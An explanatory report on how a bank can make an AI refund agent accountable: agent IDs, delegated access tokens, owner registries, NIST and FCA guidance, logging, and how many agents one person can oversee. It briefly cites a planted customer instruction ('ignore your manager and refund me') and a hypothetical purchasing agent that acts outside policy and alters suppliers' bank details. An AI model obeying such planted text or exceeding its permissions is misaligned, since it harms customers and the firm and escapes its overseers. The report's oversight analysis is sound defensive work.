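In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one conversation with one user. They compared it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. The ID would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. The system code would change if somebody changed or fine-tuned the underlying model. The ID would be attached to the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that had created this one or that it had created.

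At the bank, such an ID would distinguish run 48213 from run 48214, and a new system code would show that the supplier had updated the system. But deleting six words from the prompt would change neither code. Chan and colleagues said an ID could include the system prompt but left it out of their suggested basic version, so the bank would have to add its own record of the configuration.

An ID is useful only if the people reading it can trust it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and encrypted connections defend against much of this, but they cannot ensure that the information attached to an ID is correct or current. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

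The case for IDs rests on hypothetical scenarios rather than trials. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people, and the refund agent does both. They also thought that identifying the user might be appropriate only where the stakes are high. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for registering AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, goes further and requires every record to include a linked human operator. An ownership rule needs a similar link, because an identifier that leads only to software cannot be used to find the owner.

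### Showing whose authority an agent used

Knowing which agent made a payment does not show who authorized it. Online services usually check a program's permission with an access token, a piece of data the program presents like a pass. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a traveller can let a calendar service read an itinerary held by an airline.

The easy way to give an agent access to a service is to let it present an employee's own token. The service then cannot distinguish the agent from the employee, and its log records the agent's actions as the employee's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, in which the token identifies both the person and the agent.

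*AI Identity* (2026) describes how an agent gets such a token. The agent sends its own credential and the user's original token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token. The new token identifies the user in its "sub" (subject) field and the agent in its "act" (actor) field. The refund tool can read both fields and record that the complaints agent acted for a particular employee.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fuller version with three tokens. A person first logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token describing that person. The person registers the agent, and a second token describes the agent and perhaps its known limitations. Finally, the person signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A service checks that the tokens match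 before it grants access.

They wanted ordinary software to be able to enforce the limits. A manager could write "refund duplicate charges up to £50", have a language model translate that into formal rules, and check the translation before signing. The manager might miss a mistake, particularly in a long set of rules, but once the rules were in force the agent could not reinterpret them.

These designs mostly suit a person who has their own agent, such as a traveller booking a holiday. They fit the refund agent less well, because the customer starts each run but has no authority over the bank's money, and there may be no employee logged in at 10:04. The bank could put the head of complaints in the "sub" field under a standing delegation that he or she renews every six months. The token would then show who had accepted responsibility for the agent's refunds, as an ownership rule requires,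 but not whether that person knew about this particular refund.

A valid token does not make a refund correct, because the token would still pass every check if the agent had misread the account.

A missing token would not release the bank from its obligations to customers either. Under agency law, a principal can be bound by an agent's acts if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had authority to perform them. South and colleagues noted uncertainty about how this doctrine will apply to AI agents, but they cited a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the company responsible. Delegation records are therefore more useful for deciding who inside the bank is accountable than for deciding whether the bank itself is liable.

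### Registries that require a person's name

Some commercial software already requires organisations to link agents to people. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which is generally available, gives agents their own identities in the system that organisations use to manage accounts and access.

Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes two roles. Owners are technical administrators who manage an agent's configuration and operations. Sponsors are accountable for its purpose, for reviews of its access, and for decisions such as whether to keep it. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity and for each blueprint, the template from which an organisation creates identities. Owners are optional and can be service principals, which are accounts for software. Anyone looking up the refund agent's "owner" in this registry might therefore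 find another program. The sponsor is closer to what financial regulators mean by a named owner.

The bank could register one identity for each department's agent, with the head of the department as sponsor and members of the technology team as owners. In a Microsoft walkthrough, an organisation requires a sponsor to approve an agent's request for access, with a business justification. If the bank had required such a request for the refund tool, the head of cards would have had to approve the department's trial, and an investigator could have found out who wanted it and why.

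A compulsory field ensures that someone is named, but that person may not have agreed to the role or even know about it. A busy technician might enter whichever manager comes to mind. The bank should keep the agent switched off until the sponsor accepts the role.

### NIST's work on common standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work in 2026 on how organisations should apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published that February, consists mostly of questions. It asks which information an agent's identity must contain, whether that information should stay fixed or change with each task, and how to link an agent's action to a human authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. It also asks how agents could keep tamper-proof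 logs of their intent as well as their actions.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those responses to warn that organisations were repeating old mistakes with passwords and access. It recommended giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the person or system operating it.

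NIST has not yet finished a guide that a bank could follow. In November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", and NCCoE is the NIST centre running the project). The initial work covers only agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control. Agents from untrusted outside sources, such as one that a customer sends to argue for a refund, may not be covered until a later stage.

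### How a bank loses the connection

Shared credentials are probably the simplest way to lose track of who did what. Suppose the technology team gives all three departments' agents the same API key, a fixed password for software, for the refund tool. The log would show only that a holder of the key paid £38, so the cards department's forgotten trial would look the same as the complaints department's ordinary work. NIST pointed out that such keys do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

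When an agent uses an employee's login, the log records the agent's actions as the employee's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that an investigator may then be unable to tell whether the person or the agent was responsible. Its members reported seeing this at private equity firms, where AI assistants had access to documents and email. An employee could be wrongly blamed for an agent's mistake, or could falsely blame the agent for something the employee did.

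An unregistered agent has no entry to look up. An employee in current accounts might install one on a work laptop to clear a backlog, and it would run under that employee's user account. NIST noted that agents on individual machines make a central register harder to maintain. The bank can stop an unregistered agent from calling the refund tool directly by refusing any refund request that lacks a registered agent's token, but the agent could still open the staff refund screen in a browser and click the buttons as the employee would.

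There appears to be no independent count of agents that are unregistered or have no owner. The private equity example is an anecdote, and it concerns borrowed logins rather than missing owners. A bank can estimate the number itself by comparing the register with the accounts and keys that have used its tools.

Owners also leave their organizations. Rencore's governance software counts registered owners and sponsors whose accounts are disabled, and its documentation describes accountability in that situation as "non-functional". The feature suggests that a name can stay in the register after the person has left, but it does not show how often this happens.

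The bank should suspend the refund tool when a sponsor's account closes and restore it once a successor accepts the role. It also has to keep the former sponsor's name in its register. If the head of complaints left on 30 June and a wrong refund from 28 June came to light in August, a register that listed only the current sponsor would lead investigators to someone who was not in the job when the refund was made.

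### Chains of agents

When one agent starts others, each helper's record should include its parent's identifier. In the earlier example of 156 agents, if one of the first five helpers failed to record its parent, the bank would lose the link between the first agent and 31 others: that helper, its five children and its 25 grandchildren. Chan and colleagues also noted that a user could deliberately avoid such links by copying the text of one conversation into a new one.

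Permission has to follow the same path. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, would require services to check the whole chain of delegations. No agent could pass on more permission than it had, and an organisation could limit the chain's length. The refund tool could then reject a request that came through the complaints agent but began with the current accounts agent.

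Agents often make requests of each other in ordinary language, which makes misunderstandings likely. South and colleagues suggested that the receiving agent reply by stating precisely what it thinks it may do. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands this as permission to read two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that interpretation. The reply also gives an investigator a record of what each agent understood.

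Engineers have not settled how much a service needs to know about a helper. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reported on the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how the standards had blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. An investigator at the bank needs to identify both, because "the complaints agent" leads only to a department, while "run 48213" leads to a specific conversation.

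### Logs that record an action but not its cause

Logs can be hard to interpret even when they are complete. In one of Microsoft's activity logs, an agent appears either as an application or as a user, depending on how it connected. An administrator has to combine that log with sign-in records to find out which entries came from agents.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that places orders outside company policy and changes suppliers' bank details. Investigators have pieces of chats, prompts and tool logs, but they cannot tell from any one of them what happened. They also cannot ask the person in charge, because the agent has no named sponsor and uses an old software account with broad permissions.

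A record of approval can be misleading too. If an employee approved 300 refunds in an hour, they spent an average of 12 seconds on each. NIST warned that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, which undermines the accountability that approval is supposed to provide. The bank should record what the approver saw and how long the request was open, as well as the click.

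Even a perfect log would contain several possible causes of a wrong refund. It might show that, before issuing the refund, the agent received a shortened prompt, a vague sentence in the refund policy and a misleading message from the customer. The agent could generate an explanation, but that explanation might not describe what actually caused the refund.

The bank can learn more by rerunning the saved case, perhaps 20 times with the shortened prompt and 20 times with the original, keeping everything else the same. If the agent paid wrongly nine times with the shortened prompt and once with the original, the deletion probably made wrong payments more likely. The one wrong payment would also show that the original prompt was not completely safe. For this test, the bank needs the full text the agent received and access to the same model version, which the supplier may have retired.

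### What the bank can reasonably keep

Keeping all that text can compromise the privacy of the people in it. Flanagan compared a record of someone's visits to airline websites with the instruction that person gave an agent, which was to find a cheap flight that accommodated a medical condition and let them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. Bank customers also explain their circumstances when they complain, so a message about a duplicate charge might reveal that the customer was paying a fertility clinic or had just lost her job.

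Removing the messages would still leave some of the risk. Chan and colleagues pointed out that the times and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify its user, and that attackers or governments could obtain a database linking IDs to people. South and colleagues worried that an identity provider handling every login could track a person's agents across services. They suggested a different pseudonym for each service, although that makes the system more complex.

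The bank could reasonably keep the seven short entries for as long as it keeps the complaint file, since they add little personal information to what the file already contains. It should store a reference to each token rather than the token itself, because someone reading the log might be able to use the token. It needs to save each configuration only once, however many refunds the agent makes with it. The prompt should not contain customers' details, and the bank can store separately any that are in the agent's memory.

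The full text of messages, retrieved documents and notes needs a shorter retention limit. At 10,000 complaints a month, keeping it for six months would mean holding about 60,000 conversations. Ninety days would be better for privacy, but Citigroup's staff took about four months to discover that they had disabled several trading controls. With a ninety-day limit, a bank that slow would already have deleted the earliest evidence. Six months seems a fair compromise for an agent that moves money, with longer storage for disputed refunds. Conversations with an agent that only explains opening hours hardly need to be kept at all.

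The bank should also restrict who can read and alter the records. The head of complaints needs the full record of a disputed refund but has no reason to browse other records. The technology team may have caused the fault under investigation, so its members should not be able to edit the log.

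## What a named owner can be expected to know and control

Good records can show who owned the refund agent when it paid the wrong customer. To judge fairly whether that person did the job badly, a regulator also needs a view of what an owner could have known about the agent and what they could have done about it. UK authorities spent much of 2026 trying to provide that view.

### From the Treasury Committee to the FCA's November statement

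BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reported that at the end of 2025 the FCA thought existing rules were enough. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, disagreed. In January 2026 it criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for waiting to see how AI developed. According to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm should answer for the harm AI causes.

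HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports a complaint from some in the industry that the existing duty was unduly burdensome because it made senior managers answer for systems they did not fully understand. The FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect some understanding. Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* reports that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, supported the existing rules but asked what "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" meant when a firm used AI for important retail services.

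The Mills Review came out in July. Drawing on 140 written submissions, Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, described five roles that a person can have as AI takes on more of the work, and judged how well the senior managers regime copes with each. Applied to refunds, the roles might look like this:

| Human role | How the bank would handle a refund | Mills's view of the senior managers regime |
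|---|---|---|
| Operator | A clerk uses AI to summarise the account | Works well |
| Collaborator | The clerk and the AI work through the complaint together | Works well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a refund and the clerk decides | Works well if the clerk challenges poor recommendations |
| Approver | The AI prepares the payment and the clerk authorises it | Oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | The AI pays within set limits and staff monitor the results | Human control becomes difficult to prove |

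The bank's agent is already at the far end of this scale. It makes a customer's first refund of the year without approval, so staff only observe.

Mills's table describes accountability as clear even for observers, though "harder to exercise". Elsewhere, the review warns that a regulator might be unable to identify who was really responsible, or that the responsible person might have had no meaningful control. These statements are compatible if the table only describes whose name is on the document, which doesn't show how much power that person has. For example, the head of retail banking can be clearly responsible for refunds on paper and still have little influence over how a model interprets a complaint.

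No firm told Mills that the regime's basic approach should change. Firms wanted to know how to comply with it, and Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. He also thought that less opaque models and better testing tools might ease the problem. In *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the law firm TLT expected a forthcoming FCA paper to "set clearer benchmarks". A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* also predicted that the regime would be clarified but not changed.

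That paper, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), appeared on 19 October, in time for the committee's deadline. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and the firms testing AI with its help. LawFuel lists its three subjects as the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Lawyers disagreed about how much the paper had settled. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argued that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). With guidance by example, a manager can see that a firm is doing better than the poor examples and worse than the good ones without learning whether it has done enough.

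The uncertainty matters more if penalties follow. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers had warned the FCA was preparing supervisory and enforcement action over failings it had found at more than 200 firms. Lawyers who advise those firms have some interest in giving such warnings, and no penalties had followed by early December.

The FCA's page on AI agents followed on 24 November. It did not change who is responsible, even for agents that a firm buys from a supplier. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) gives the most useful details for an owner. A firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and which controls it needs to manage those risks in real time and under stress. Six days later, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*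 (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

International guidance is at an earlier stage. In June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, proposed 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The board put them out for consultation, and Mills noted that international bodies were not yet trying to set comprehensive standards. A British manager could check the bank's plans against the practices, but following them would not prove compliance with UK law.

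### Reasonable steps for the refund agent

The legal standard is what a competent manager in the same position would have done. The FCA's expectations suggest five kinds of step for the head of retail banking, who answers for the refund agent. The figures are illustrative, and the FCA could expect more.

| Step | What the head of retail banking arranges | What they could show the FCA later |
|---|---|---|
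| Limits | Ceilings of £50 a refund and £2,000 a day, built into the tool | The settings, the reasons for them, and a test in which the tool rejected a £51 refund |
| Monitoring | A weekly check of 100 refunds and 100 refusals | The results, and how many planted errors the reviewers caught |
| Escalation | Four wrong refunds in a week go to the head of complaints the same day; a second bad week goes to the head of retail banking | Who received each warning, when, and what they did |
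| Stopping power | Named people who can switch off the refund tool at any hour | The date of the last drill and how long it took |
| Evidence of challenge | Questions to the technology team and the supplier before each approval | The questions, the answers, and anything the manager delayed or refused |

The weekly check has to include refusals because a list of refunds doesn't show the customers whom the agent wrongly turned away. The FCA may care more about those customers than about overpayments such as an undeserved £38 refund, which harm the bank, because its Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers.

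The reviewers need checking too. Mills warned that human oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on what the model produces. The bank could test for this by adding ten refunds it knows are wrong to each week's sample. If the reviewers catch seven of the ten, they are probably missing about three in ten of the real errors. If they report two real errors that week, there may have been three.

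The power to stop the agent is little use if the bank cannot cope without the agent. The agent handles 10,000 complaints a month, or about 476 each working day. If a clerk needs 20 minutes per complaint, the bank would need about 23 people working seven-hour days to replace it. Suppose the bank has kept eight. The head of retail banking could still switch the agent off, but everyone involved in the decision would know that thousands of customers would soon be waiting for an answer. The manager should either keep enough trained staff or arrange a simpler fallback, such as paying small claims automatically and leaving the rest in a queue.

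Genuine challenge is the hardest step to prove. Carlos Abarca was fined after relying on a supplier's assurance without investigating it enough, so a manager now has a strong reason to put questions in writing. Written questions can also be just for show, so the record is more persuasive if some of the answers changed a decision, for example if the manager postponed a new model version because the supplier had not tested it on disputed charges. A manager who approved 30 changes in a row without delaying any may have had an excellent team, but the FCA would reasonably want to see how the manager knew the changes were sound.

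### What a manager can show, and what nobody can

The head of retail banking can use saved configurations and tests to prove which tools the agent had and what its limits would block. The weekly checks also give a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If reviewers examined 1,200 refunds over 12 weeks and found 12 errors, the true error rate would probably be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, assuming the reviewers caught every error and nobody changed the agent during that time.

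Nobody can show that the agent will never make a particular mistake, or prove from the log why it refunded one customer and refused another with a similar complaint. The supplier's own engineers might not be able to explain the decision either.

It is unreasonable to punish a manager for not knowing something that nobody could have known. But the manager can know that the agent makes errors nobody can explain, and can limit the harm those errors cause. An unexplained error rate of 1% may be tolerable when each refund is at most £50 and a customer can ask a person to review the decision. If the same manager raised the limit to £5,000, or let the agent close customers' accounts, the lack of an explanation would be no defence, because the manager knew about it when giving the agent more power.

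This approach fits the regime better than requiring technical expertise. The FCA already asks whether a manager sought a proper explanation of matters outside their field. The head of retail banking doesn't have to understand how a language model selects its next word, but should be able to say, without asking the technology team, what the agent may do, how often it goes wrong, and who can stop it.

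### Blame without control

Critics of named ownership worry that it lets a firm blame someone for an AI agent that nobody controls. This worry is based on two academic arguments, which are less similar than they first appear.

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for a machine only if they can foresee and control what it does. The operator of an ordinary machine usually can, but a machine that learns as it works may follow rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot read. Matthias concluded that neither could fairly be blamed for some of its actions, which left a responsibility gap. The refund agent's model does not retrain itself between updates, but the notes it saves and the messages it reads have a similar effect.

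In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure even when that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases was the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Automation had given pilots little practice for such a moment, but much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

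At the bank, the obvious candidate for a crumple zone is the clerk who approves customers' second refunds of the year, perhaps with a few seconds to look at each. The head of complaints is another if the bank makes them the agent's owner but lets the technology team change the model without asking them. The head of retail banking is at less risk, having helped decide whether to use the agent, how many staff to keep and who could stop it. The senior managers regime gives some protection against Elish's problem because it directs regulators' attention towards the people who make such decisions, but it can't stop a bank from quietly dismissing the clerk.

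Matthias's and Elish's objections call for opposite remedies. If a manager had to answer for every wrong refund regardless of what they did, somebody would always be responsible, but often unfairly. The reasonable-steps standard avoids that unfairness but accepts that sometimes no individual will be at fault. The bank would still have to compensate its customers in those cases. This is the better tradeoff because customers can be compensated without finding anyone guilty, while unfair blame can damage a manager's career.

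The word "responsibility" also covers several things, and naming an owner can establish some of them without the others. Mills cited *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, which separates blame for a harm from the duties to explain it to the people affected, answer for it to the public, and prevent it. Naming the head of complaints can ensure that a customer gets an explanation, that the regulator has someone to question, and that someone spends part of each week looking for problems, but it cannot make that person blameworthy for something they could not have prevented.

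The trading cases offer little evidence that regulators treat owners as crumple zones, but an employer could do so without leaving any public record.

### Managers already answer for people they cannot predict

One reply to Matthias is that businesses have long held managers responsible for things they could not foresee in detail. A head of complaints with 20 clerks does not know what each will write to a customer this afternoon. The head chooses and trains them, limits how much they can pay out, reads some of their letters and acts when one of them keeps making mistakes. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued similarly in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that robots and self-driving cars usually work under the supervision of people, who carry the responsibility.

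The reply shows that control does not require prediction. In some respects the agent is even easier to manage than a clerk. It cannot exceed a limit built into the refund tool. The bank can also test it more than a clerk would tolerate, by giving it the same complaint 20 times or trying it on 300 old complaints before it deals with customers.

The comparison also fails in other places, most importantly because clerks make different mistakes from one another. Suppose the bank issues a new refund policy, and each of 20 clerks has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, one clerk gets it wrong and mishandles about 500 of the month's 10,000 complaints. Now suppose a single agent handles all 10,000 and also has a 5% chance of misreading the policy. The average is still 500, but the agent will probably mishandle none, and if it does misread the policy, it will mishandle every complaint to which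 the policy applies. A clerk's colleague might also notice that something looked odd, whereas copies of the agent would all read the policy the same way.

Clerks also have reasons to be careful, because the FCA's conduct rules apply to most of them and they can lose their jobs. A clerk can ask about an instruction that seems strange, and will not obey a letter that says "ignore your manager and refund me". An agent might question an odd instruction or ignore a planted one, but the bank cannot count on either and cannot punish the agent afterwards. Managers rely on these habits in clerks without writing them down, but for an agent the bank has to replace them with tests and limits.

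Experience is also a less reliable guide. A head of complaints can reasonably trust a clerk with slightly harder cases after the clerk has done a year of good work, because the clerk will be much the same person next month. The agent may be running on a different model by then. It may also handle a complicated dispute well and fail at a simple one, so the owner can infer less about easy cases from its success with hard ones than they could with a person.

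Comparing the agent to a human clerk justifies holding managers responsible for an unpredictable worker, but it understates how much checking the agent needs. A manager who supervised the agent exactly as they supervised good clerks would therefore be making a mistake, and perhaps failing to take reasonable steps.

### A reason to refuse

Another reply is that the threat of personal blame influences behaviour before anything goes wrong. Mills thought the regime could restrain firms in a technological race, when they might otherwise put growth above everything else and accept penalties as worth incurring.

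Suppose an agent would save the bank £1 million a year and carries a 5% chance of a £2 million fine. The expected fine is £100,000, so a bank that considered only the money would go ahead. The senior manager, however, receives only a small part of the saving, perhaps through a bonus, and a finding of misconduct could end their career. They therefore have reason to ask for lower limits or a longer trial, and to refuse if the bank will provide neither.

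It is hard to establish whether managers really behave this way. Most of the agents that Mills found in use were narrow and had people overseeing them. We would expect that from cautious managers, but also from any company trying out a new technology. Refusals rarely leave a public record, and Citigroup's missing limit shows that a known weakness can go unrepaired despite the threat of personal sanctions.

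The incentive can also lead to bad decisions. A nervous manager might refuse a refund agent that would have treated customers better than tired clerks do, and nobody would investigate the longer waits that resulted. Another might approve a doubtful agent and put the effort into extensive paperwork. Firms told Mills that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make them more confident about adopting autonomous AI. Firms have an interest in saying this, but they are right that a vague threat discourages good uses along with bad ones.

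Above all, a manager can refuse an agent only if they have the authority to make that decision. If the chief operations officer has already signed a contract to put the same agent in every department, the head of retail banking's reluctance may have no effect. The bank should therefore settle the right to refuse, and to withdraw consent later, along with the owner's other powers before it names an owner.

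### How many agents one person can oversee

UK regulators have set no maximum number of agents for each owner. Research on robots provides a starting point. Dan Olsen and Stephen Bart Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), estimated how many robots a person could control by dividing the time a robot stays usefully active after an instruction by the time the person needs to spend on it. If a coding agent works for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of an engineer's attention, the engineer could run

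30 ÷ 5 = 6 agents.

In ideal conditions, the engineer could manage at most six agents. In practice, two agents may need help at once, and the engineer loses time remembering what each was doing.

The refund agent takes its requests from customers, so staff spend their time checking it. At five minutes a case, the weekly sample of 100 refunds and 100 refusals takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. A full-time reviewer on a 35-hour week could cover two such agents, leaving only 1 hour and 40 minutes to investigate what they found.

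A sample of 200 is almost as informative about 100,000 complaints as about 10,000. The bank could therefore give one well-understood agent ten times as much work without needing many more reviewers, although each percentage point of error would then cause more total harm. Ten different agents, each with its own prompt and tools, would need ten samples. When a bank limits how much one person oversees, it should count different configurations and kinds of work as well as conversations.

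Workload planning should also allow for days when many agents go wrong at once. Suppose one employee responds to warnings from 12 agents. Each agent normally produces two warnings a day, and each warning takes 15 minutes to investigate, so the work takes six hours. If the supplier then updates the model that all 12 agents use and warnings rise to eight per agent, the employee has 24 hours of work that day. In six hours they could properly oversee only three of the agents, at a time when oversight matters most. Twelve agents on unrelated models would be less likely to go wrong together.

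Software can help an owner oversee more work by sorting warnings or checking each refund before the agent pays it. Mills noted that firms increasingly combine agents that check one another's work. But a checker built on the same model as the agent may misread the refund policy in the same way, so the bank should test it with planted errors, as it does its human reviewers.

The number of agents the head of retail banking can own depends on how many decisions the agents send up, because that person will not be reading samples or answering routine warnings. If each agent requires one serious decision a month, and each decision takes two hours to prepare for properly, ten agents would take 20 hours a month and 40 would take 80, about half of a full-time job. Well before reaching 40 agents, the manager would probably be approving decisions based on summaries of summaries. The bank should treat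 that as a reason to appoint another owner or turn down the next agent.
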